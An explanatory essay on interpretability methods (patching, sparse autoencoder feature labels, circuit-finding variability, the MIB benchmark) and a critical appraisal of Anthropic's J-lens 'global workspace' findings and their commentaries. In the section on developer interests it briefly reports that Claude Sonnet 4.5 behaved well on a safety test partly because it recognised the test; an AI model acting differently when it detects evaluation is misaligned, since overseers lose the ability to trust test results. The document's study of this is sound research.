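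Patching can also locate information. The researcher copies all of one layer's activations at one word, then repeats this for every layer and word. Copying at "boat" might have the largest effect in early layers, and copying at "bank" in the middle layers. In the last layers, copying might have an effect only at the final word, where the model makes its prediction. The results show where the deciding information is at each layer, but not where the model computed it, since patching a component that only passes the information on will also have a large effect.

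Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give the usual argument for patching, that it only sets components to values they would actually take on some input. But the choice of comparison sentence largely determines what the experiment tests. In their example, *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to*, the next word should be "Mary". If the comparison sentence replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers "Mary" to a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary".

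Researchers can catch most mistakes with a few extra runs. To check the code, they can copy a run's activations back into the same run, which must leave F exactly as it was. Copying activations from another river sentence should change F very little. Patching randomly chosen heads shows how large an effect to expect from any head. Researchers should also patch the important components together, because the effects of patching them one at a time often don't sum to the combined effect.

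### How features get their labels

The feature ablation above relied on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

Here σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

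$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct h accurately while keeping the total strength of its active features low. At "bank" in the fishermen's sentence, it might reconstruct the activations as 4.1 times feature 212, plus 2.0 times feature 9,870, plus a few others and an error. For a layer of Gemma 2 2B with 2,304 activations per token, a typical autoencoder has 73,728 features.

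This objective has no term for concepts or for the model's output. Shi and colleagues report a test on data drawn from just two clusters. An autoencoder with 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the objective than the best two-feature autoencoder over a wide range of λ. Splitting a concept into many features can therefore lower the loss without revealing finer concepts in the model.

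The features also come without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Another model then scores the label, for example by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Such labels can mislead in several ways:

- The strongest examples may be unrepresentative, and people find patterns easily. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated random directions.
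- Nobody may have tested whether the feature stays silent elsewhere. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores each label on four active and four inactive texts and takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates. A label such as "English text" might match all four active texts but reject none of the inactive ones, so it would score 0. A label that rejected two of the four would score 0.67.
- The feature may respond to a word that goes with the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) requires a "reasoning" feature to stay silent on other texts that merely contain phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
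- The feature may be silent where its label says it should be active. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", for which a separate feature had taken over. The training objective encourages this, because one active feature incurs a lower penalty than two.
- The score may depend on the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and their wording. It concludes that such choices dominate the variance in scores.
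- A label describes what activates a feature, which may not reveal what the feature does. Anthropic tested this in May 2026 with groups of features that had similar strongest examples. A language model had to pick the one that would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 from the examples alone. With information about the tokens and later features that each candidate promotes, it improved to 0.355.

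Labels also affect steering results, because researchers use them to choose which feature to steer with. On the Gemma benchmark mentioned earlier, sparse autoencoders did poorly at steering. When other researchers replaced the automatic labels with supervised ones, the autoencoders' scores approached those of a fine-tuned model, so the earlier poor results were partly due to the automatic labels.

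### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network control to this whole procedure. A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions were the trained model, the model before training, and two with random parameters whose average and spread matched the trained ones, one of which kept the trained embeddings. They also ran a control in which they fed the trained model new random numbers at each token, so the same word gave a different input each time.

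They sampled 100 features per autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to generate the labels. Their main measure was "fuzzing", in which the language model is given texts with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marks fit the label. For the largest Pythia model, the AUROC curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for the two versions. A third common measure is how well the model still predicts text when its activations are replaced by reconstructions. It is uninformative here because an untrained model predicts badly with or without the replacement.

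The likely explanation is the same as for probes that do well on random networks: each word still has its own list of numbers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for one rare word, and a label that names the word will be correct. To test this explanation, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

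where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones, it generally stayed lower. The trained models therefore had features that the random ones lacked, but the label scores did not reflect the difference.

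The title claims more than the results show. In the smallest models, label scores were noticeably lower for the random versions, and Heap and colleagues write only that the scores "can be surprisingly similar". They also say they are not claiming that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Many reports use a high average label score as evidence of learned computation, and this result undermines that use.

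### Stronger tests of sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder did, so that chance largely determined which texts activated which feature. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to where they began. The paper summarises the comparison as follows:

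| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a named concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying for this section because causal editing is an intervention. It tests whether changing a few features changes one fact about, say, a city, without changing others. A good score would normally count as better evidence than a good label.

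But the baselines are only partly random. Whatever the researchers didn't freeze was still trained on the data, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. Shi and colleagues add that the editing result comes from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. At the other two sites tested, trained and partly random autoencoders both scored near 0.5, so the comparison there is uninformative. They also cite an experiment on the Mary and John task in which an autoencoder with frozen directions did much worse than trained ones. So the table is good evidence against relying on these four scores, but weaker evidence that the learned directions are meaningless.

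Tests with known answers allow a more direct comparison. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When all the directions were equally common, one popular type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while another type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types tested explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

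Chess gives a more encouraging result for autoencoders. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which features from a network trained on lists of chess moves reconstructed the board state with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for features from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues respond that chess differs from language, where useful concepts are often rare words that even a random network keeps apart. The chess and language results are compatible if the random control does well only on properties close to the surface of the text.

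Researchers can also check individual features by retraining the autoencoder and seeing whether they recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but some recurred in nearly all and others in almost none. Removing the unstable features, which rarely recurred, hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their lower frequency.

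As a group, the unstable features cover much the same region of activation space in every run, so they aren't pure noise. But any one of them may have no counterpart if someone else trains the autoencoder. A label can hint that its feature is unstable, since 38.9% of labels for unstable features contained the word "substring", against 11.3% for stable ones. If a report's main finding depends on one feature, a reader should ask whether that feature appeared in a second run.

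### Features that seemed unique to one model

A crosscoder's training objective can also create apparent differences between models. Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024 as a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, such as a base model and its chat version. Each feature has one strength but two directions, one for each model. A feature whose direction is long in the chat model and close to zero in the base model seems unique to the chat model, which would suggest that further training created the concept.

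According to Shi and colleagues, a follow-up report in 2025 traced part of this pattern to the sparsity penalty. The original penalty multiplied a feature's strength by the sum of the lengths of its two directions, one for each model. Suppose both models have the same concept, with directions of length 1. One shared feature of strength 1 then adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, each apparently unique to one model, also add 2, so the objective doesn't favor the shared one. If the penalty instead treats the two directions as one long list, the shared feature adds √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, and the separate ones still add 2. The follow-up found no unique features with a joint penalty of this kind.

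The apparently unique features were also active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a toy model in which they knew which factors the two networks shared. It appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 factors and disappeared when it had 4,096 features for 450. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models, so when features are scarce, the crosscoder learns a unique one only if it would be active very often.

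Giving a small set of shared features a lower penalty reduced the problem, and the revised crosscoder still found the expected difference in behaviour. The researchers did not estimate what share of the original unique features were artefacts. A sensible control for a claim that a feature exists in only one model is to train a crosscoder on two models known to share the concept and count how many features still appear unique to one of them.

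### One model, one task and 15,840 analyses

Circuits depend on the researcher's choices at least as much as features do. Mahale (2026) measured this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task (indirect object identification). Software for finding circuits scores each of the model's 32,491 connections and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation: the objective used to score connections, the ablation method, the source of the comparison sentences, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed.

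Mahale fixed the plan, including the thresholds for success, in a time-stamped public commit before the main run. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit under the size rule and the other 8,279 did not. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement gave the layers the behaviour mainly depended on (early, middle or late) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed.

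A flip occurs when two combinations of settings give different statements. If n_c of the N combinations give statement c, the flip rate is

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If ten analyses produced six "early" statements and four "late" ones, F would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53. Mahale's result was 0.73, out of a maximum of about 0.89 for the nine statements that occurred. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the circuits. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts the first and came from 28.5%.

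An obvious remedy is for everyone to agree on one of the choices, but this helps very little:

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| Evaluation metric | 0.594 |
| Ablation method | 0.701 |
| Scoring objective | 0.702 |
| Size threshold | 0.707 |
| Source of comparison sentences | 0.709 |
| Prompt wording | 0.723 |
| Random seed | 0.731 |

Circuit size, which results from these choices, matters more than any of them. If the statement mentions only the layers, the flip rate falls to 0.57. Comparing only circuits of equal size lowers it further, to 0.27. Much of the 0.73 therefore comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, and 0.27 is the better figure for disagreement about *where* the behaviour is. Even 0.27 may slightly understate that disagreement, because circuits with 5,000 or more connections gave no flips within each size.

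Mahale tested whether the circuits are equally good descriptions of one mechanism by checking which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015), and the median pair shared only 4% of its connections. But circuits of equal size disagreed less than random ones did, with flip rates of 0.27 and 0.42 for the full statement, so the method does find something.

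The study is a preprint by one author about one small model, one task and one software library. It gives no direct evidence about larger models, other tasks or circuits that researchers have worked out by hand and tested in several ways. The flip rate also counts every combination equally, though an expert might reject some. Over half the surviving circuits came from a single evaluation metric, because the size rule discarded most of the others. Mahale reports these problems and has planned a replication on Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. For now, the study justifies asking whether the main claim about any circuit holds under a different metric and a different size, which a report with only one setting can't show.

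### Tests with known answers

Benchmarks try to settle which methods deserve trust. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compare methods on four tasks with fixed data and comparison sentences. To judge a circuit C, they ablate everything outside it and calculate its faithfulness

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m measures the model's preference for the right answer, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the ablated one and 3 for the circuit, f is 0.75. They compute f at ten circuit sizes, which avoids Mahale's problem with size. They then measure how far the curve lies from 1.

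A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, but it may not be the mechanism the model uses. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a model to carry out the Mary and John task with a circuit they had specified, following an earlier project called InterpBench. There they could check each connection against the right answer. The April 2025 version of the paper gives these results:

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance from full faithfulness (lower is better) |
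|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast approximation, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Fast approximation, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Slower, more accurate approximation | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor result may be because they used too few examples, since the method is slow, and because it tests connections one at a time. Mean ablation did slightly better than counterfactual ablation on the planted circuit and much worse on GPT-2. However, the GPT-2 test used counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found in the same way.

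MIB's other track tests whether a method can find a single variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but copies in the activations that the method identified as the carry from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Across the tasks, features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than ordinary neurons. In the test of finding the answer to easy science questions in Gemma 2, for instance, the swap succeeded 82% of the time with neurons and 70% with autoencoder features, averaged over layers. Directions trained specifically for the variable did better, at 88%.

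The main objection to planted circuits is that success on them may not carry over to mechanisms that a model learns by itself. Researchers don't know which algorithm a model has learned through ordinary training, so they force a known one on it to have an answer to check against. But the forced mechanism may be unusually tidy, without the backup routes and overlapping features of an ordinary model, and a method could do well because of that tidiness.

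Board games partly solve this problem, because the network trains normally and the rules still determine the state of the board. But scores on board games can also mislead. In the chess study, features from the first layer scored 0.52 at reconstructing the board, although probes found little information about it there. When the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. The rules also specify only what there is to represent, so researchers can't use them to confirm a claim about how the network computes it.

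A planted circuit is therefore most useful for identifying methods that fail even when the answer is known. The results for exact patching show that such a failure needs an explanation before anyone discards the method, because the cause could be too few examples. If a method succeeds, that is evidence mainly that it works on mechanisms similar to the planted one.

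## Judging a developer's findings about its own closed model

Researchers can test a method on a planted circuit because they know the right answer, and outsiders can rerun the test. When a developer reports a finding about its own closed model, outsiders have no known answer to check it against and can't rerun the experiments. Anthropic published such a finding in its own web journal in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Claude has something like a "global workspace", which some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought.

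### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can still check a good deal without the model's parameters:

- **The method.** Another team should be able to repeat the analysis on a different model from the description alone. That requires the formulas, the number of prompts, the layers and the thresholds.
- **The code.** Released code reveals choices that the text leaves out. It can't confirm the numbers for the closed model, but outsiders can run it on an open-weight one.
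- **Raw examples.** Examples chosen at random show what the method usually produces. Hand-picked ones show the best it can produce.
- **Failures.** Nearly every method fails on some tasks, so a report without failures is probably incomplete.
- **An open-weight test.** If the effect also appears in an open-weight model, others can look for mistakes in the analysis.
- **Outside commentators.** It matters who chose them, what they stand to gain, and whether they ran any experiments themselves.
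- **A version history.** Without one, the developer can change a claim after critics have responded to it.

### How a developer's interests affect what it publishes

A company's commercial and reputational interests can affect what it publishes about its model, how it words the findings and when it releases them. If it runs ten studies and publishes only the three with attractive results, all three may be correct and still give readers a false picture of the model. The company can also describe an ordinary result in exciting words, or hold back an embarrassing one until it has a fix. Readers can compare a press summary with the results behind it, but they can't see the unpublished studies and can rarely tell why the company chose a publication date.

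A developer has the strongest interest in its own closed model, which is a reason to look harder for unreported failures and weak controls in its findings. But that interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and only the developer can study the model's internals, so ignoring its findings would mean ignoring nearly all the evidence.

The findings only partly serve Anthropic's interests. A model with a humanlike workspace attracts attention, and a tool that reads unspoken thoughts supports the company's reputation for safety research. But Gurnee and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well on a safety test partly because it recognised the test, which is unflattering to the product.

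### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. Before it applies the network's final step to an earlier layer's activations, it corrects for what the later layers usually do.

To find the correction, the researchers measure how a tiny change to each activation at layer ℓ changes the final layer's activations. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over 1,000 prompts:

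$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here t is the token where the change occurs, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The readout is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

which is the logit lens with J_ℓ added.

Suppose raising one activation by 0.01 raises the later score of "spider" by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, so this activation gets an average weight of 2 for "spider". The weights for all the activations form a direction, the J-lens vector for "spider". Averaging makes the vector reflect a general tendency to say "spider" at some point, with little influence from effects peculiar to one text.

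Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors in positive amounts, usually no more than 25. Without the limit on the number of vectors, they could add up to almost any activation, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations.

The method passes the first two checks fairly well. The article gives the formulas and the number of prompts, though the number of vectors varies between experiments and the researchers call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), links to code for the core methods and to a demonstration on open-weight models. The interpretability site Neuronpedia hosts the demonstration, and readers can enter their own prompts there instead of relying on Anthropic's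 examples.

### Five properties of a workspace

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues derived five properties from this theory and tested the J-space for each:

| Property | Main test | Result |
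|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" in its activations | The new item was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Control on request | Ask it to think about citrus fruit while it copies an unrelated sentence | Requested concepts appeared in a substantial share of trials, and almost never without a request |
| Internal reasoning | Swap the unstated middle step of a two-step question | The answer changed as predicted in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
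| Flexible use | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts that ask for different facts | 76 of 192 trials succeeded, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | Answers about the language changed, but the model kept writing Spanish |

Success on verbal report is the least surprising and least informative result, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output.

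The results for flexible use are much weaker than the example in Anthropic's summary, where a single swap turned Paris into Beijing, French into Chinese and Europe into Asia. The standard swap succeeded in only 40% of all trials, working best for countries and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representation of them may not match the J-lens vectors for number words. The mismatch explanation needs further evidence, because it could be offered for almost any failed swap.

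### Swapping a step in the model's reasoning

One prompt in the reasoning test reads *The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is*. The model has to identify the animal before it can give the number, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains "spider". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then swap it for "ant" with

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

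V contains the two J-lens vectors, c is the amount of each in the activations h, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains 3.0 of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the new activations contain 0.2 of "spider" and 3.0 of "ant", and the rest of h stays the same. The model's answer changes from 8 to 6.

The "ant" vector might already contain some of the answer "6", in which case swapping it in would bypass the reasoning. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. The animal swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which is good evidence that the model computes the animal first.

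In a further control, the J-space made up a small part of the activations but had most of the effect on the model's answers. For each middle step, such as "China", the researchers built a direction without the J-lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split this direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its normal value.

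The experiment with Spanish text is smaller, with only eight passages, but its results are harder to explain away. After the swap to "French", the model identified the passage's language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Almost every trial fitted this pattern. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence in a readout did not show whether the model was using it.

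### Blocking the J-space

The most ambitious experiment removes much of the J-space at once. At every token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activations' components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They did this across a band of layers, using three band widths for light, medium and heavy ablation. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from saying the answer. The summary describes this as deleting the J-space "entirely", which is too strong because the ablation covered only ten vectors per token, in only some of the layers.

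The ablation was tested on fourteen tasks. Even the heavy version hardly affected scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding answers in a passage, or judging sentiment and whether a sentence is acceptable English. But scores on two-step questions fell to near zero. The ablated Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. The ablation lowered scores on school mathematics problems less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

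These results make general damage an unlikely explanation, since a badly damaged model would also fail the multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning depends on the J-space and automatic processing doesn't. But the results could also reflect whether a task requires the model to produce words that aren't in front of it. The tasks the model can still do mostly let it choose an option or copy words from a passage, while the others don't. J-lens vectors are directions that make the model say particular words, so removing them might make those words harder to produce even when a task requires little reasoning. Sparing the most likely next tokens reduces this problem, but it doesn't protect words the model would say several tokens later.

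Ablating the J-space sharply lowered scores on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, which is awkward for the researchers' explanation. They list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks, and Anthropic writes in its summary that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. A useful test would be to give the ablated model two-step questions with multiple-choice answers. The model should still fail if reasoning needs the J-space, but do much better if the ablation only hinders the production of words.

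The terms also need to be defined before the experiment. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, no automatic task could turn out to need it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, so a stronger test would have other people label new tasks "flexible" or "automatic" before anyone runs the ablation.

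### The functional claim and consciousness

Philosophers call a mental state *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, and *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it feels like to be in it. Gurnee and colleagues make a claim about access, which could be true of a system that feels nothing, and they take no position on feeling. In the form used earlier, their claim is that in several Claude models, a small part of the middle layers' activations has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports and infers, for the prompts tested.

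When the researchers blocked part of the J-space while Claude described its own experience, its language became flat and mechanical. Control perturbations of the same size had little effect. The language also became flat when Claude described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The ablation therefore affects how Claude writes about anyone's experience, and it gives no special evidence that Claude has experiences.

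### Dehaene and Naccache

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by the cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory. They also posted it on their own site as *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

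They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also disclose that they exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, while the report was still changing, "partly in response to our queries". They put later findings in italics, so a reader can compare some of their objections with what the researchers added:

- **Sudden entry.** In the human brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, an event called ignition, and their first draft objected that nobody had shown this in Claude. In an added experiment, the researchers blended the input for two countries in varying proportions, using 16 pairs and 40 sentences. Early layers followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the model's depth, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other.
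- **Capacity.** About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, but people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Added tests with word lists found about six unrelated words in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer.
- **Deliberate avoidance.** They suggested testing whether the model can hold back an obvious answer. The researchers gave it a passage that implied France and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected naming, but it made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often.

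Dehaene and Naccache still see large differences between Claude and a brain. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and its layers run in one direction, without the loops that sustain activity in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache don't regard the lack of proof that Claude feels anything as a serious objection. They expect the question of subjective experience to disappear once scientists understand how the brain processes conscious information, but the experiments on Claude can't test that view.

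Their questions clearly improved the report. Their enthusiasm is weaker evidence, because the result supports their own theory and they ran no experiments on the model. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft, which doesn't undermine their arguments but is relevant when judging their independence.

### Butlin and colleagues

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, most of whom work at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. They separate three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some representations, which they call a *privileged set*, are especially accessible for reasoning and report. The second is that these representations form a *privileged stream*, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has. The third is that the stream has the full structure of a *global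 workspace*, with specialised modules that compete to enter it and all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the set and suggestive evidence for the stream. For example, Gurnee and colleagues identified attention heads that copy J-space contents between tokens. When they ablated those heads, Claude reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, while ablating random heads did not lower the rate. Butlin and colleagues note that the scores used to find these heads are averages, so the heads might copy only parts of the J-space, or copy it inaccurately. They accept the term "global workspace" but say the experiments don't establish separate modules, as Gurnee and colleagues also state.

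They remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness and recommend modestly increasing its estimated probability. They also call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has uncovered so far. Quoting only that claim would misrepresent their conclusion. Their organisation exists to study this possibility, so a positive result also makes its work more important.

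### What Neel Nanda replicated

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the only commentary that includes new experiments. He finds the evidence for a working memory inside the model compelling. He thinks the J-lens is better than the logit lens for reading that memory and is somewhat persuaded that the J-lens will be useful in practice. He offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

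Anthropic gave him an advance draft. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from 25 short texts. This was cheap, and a coding agent did much of the work fairly well. The results varied considerably:

| Finding in Claude | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swaps change what the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| The middle layers form a distinct block | Similar blocks, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
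| Instructions change what the lens shows | Moderate success |
| English words mediate tasks in other languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| The typo test | Replicated |
| The word-association test | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because his data allowed only one right answer |
| Swapping the middle step changes two-step answers | Weak effect, and swapping the final answer always worked better |
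| The lens shows planned rhymes | Failed |
| The lens shows intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda writes that he replicated the core claims. The table supports this for the method, since the lens finds meaningful content in Qwen and some swaps change Qwen's output, but it gives much weaker support for the claim about reasoning. He had singled out the rhyme and arithmetic examples as especially convincing in Claude, and both failed in Qwen. He thinks the cause may be an experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities.

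The result on two-step questions has a similar problem. If "France" and "Paris" have related directions, swapping the direction for "France" may also partly swap the one for "Paris", without any intermediate step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and contained too many such pairs. The test therefore can't distinguish reasoning through "France" from a direct effect on the answer.

His list includes no test of flexible use or selectivity, such as the France-for-China swaps, the Spanish passages or the experiment that blocks the J-space. The evidence for those two properties therefore still comes only from Anthropic.

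Nanda's team also noticed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" in Qwen's readouts of ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model miss puns and rhymes more often, though ablating them had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. It is useful here mainly because it shows that outsiders could use the lens to find something Anthropic had not reported.

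### How this compares with journal review

In some ways, these commentators did more than most reviewers. Nanda's team rebuilt the method on another model, while NeurIPS reviewers don't have to run code. Dehaene and Naccache obtained additional experiments, as good journal referees sometimes do. All three commentaries are signed and public, so readers can weigh the commentators' expertise and interests.

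But Anthropic chose the commentators, whereas a journal editor picks reviewers without the authors' approval and can refuse to publish until the authors answer an objection. Two of the three commentaries also mainly interpret the results, so only one commentator checked the method in practice.

The commentaries also provide a partial version history. Dehaene and Naccache describe which findings arrived late, and Anthropic can't edit the copy of the commentary that the two host on their own site. A full history would include the earlier drafts, so readers could also see which claims the researchers dropped or softened.

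### Objections and how to test them

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the method assumes what it is meant to find and that the layer structure doesn't appear in open models.

The charge of circularity is correct for verbal report, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a link with what the model says is expected from how the lens is built. The charge may also apply to part of the evidence for broadcasting, the idea that many parts of the network receive the J-space's contents. Butlin and colleagues note that a lens built from effects on the output should tend to pick out influential directions. A fair control would use directions that affect later layers just as strongly but don't correspond to words. If the J-space still reached more of the network than those directions did, its influence would need an explanation other than how the lens selects directions.

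The objection is weaker against selectivity, the finding that swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the model's answers about the language but not the language it continues writing in. A lens built from effects on future words could just as well have found a direction that changed both.

Hoel's objection about layers is easier to settle. Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude's layers into early, middle and late blocks by how similar the J-lens vectors are from one layer to the next. They admit that some models have more gradual transitions and that showing only 25 evenly spaced layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Nanda found less distinct blocks in Qwen. Researchers could run the same analysis on every layer of a dozen open-weight models, with untrained copies as a control.

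The forum post about a failed replication on GPT-2 is weaker evidence against the claim because GPT-2 can't reliably do many of the tasks, so it may have no intermediate steps to find. The post's warning about commas and other common tokens applies to larger models too. Nanda similarly advises researchers to match test difficulty to the model and to read individual results.

Gurnee and colleagues list several other limits. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. It finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, either because there is nothing to find or because it doesn't work there. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and they have not measured how often this happens. A simple way to measure it would be to draw 500 readouts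 at random, mix them with readouts from unrelated texts, and ask people who don't know the source to match them to the right passages.

New data could therefore resolve the disputes about layers, two-step reasoning, blocked tasks and unreadable results. It could also show whether shared mechanisms control the J-space, as Butlin and colleagues' idea of a stream requires. The case for calling the J-space a "global workspace" would also depend on how much of the original theory that name should imply. None of this data would show whether Claude feels anything, unless one already accepts a theory that links feeling to access.

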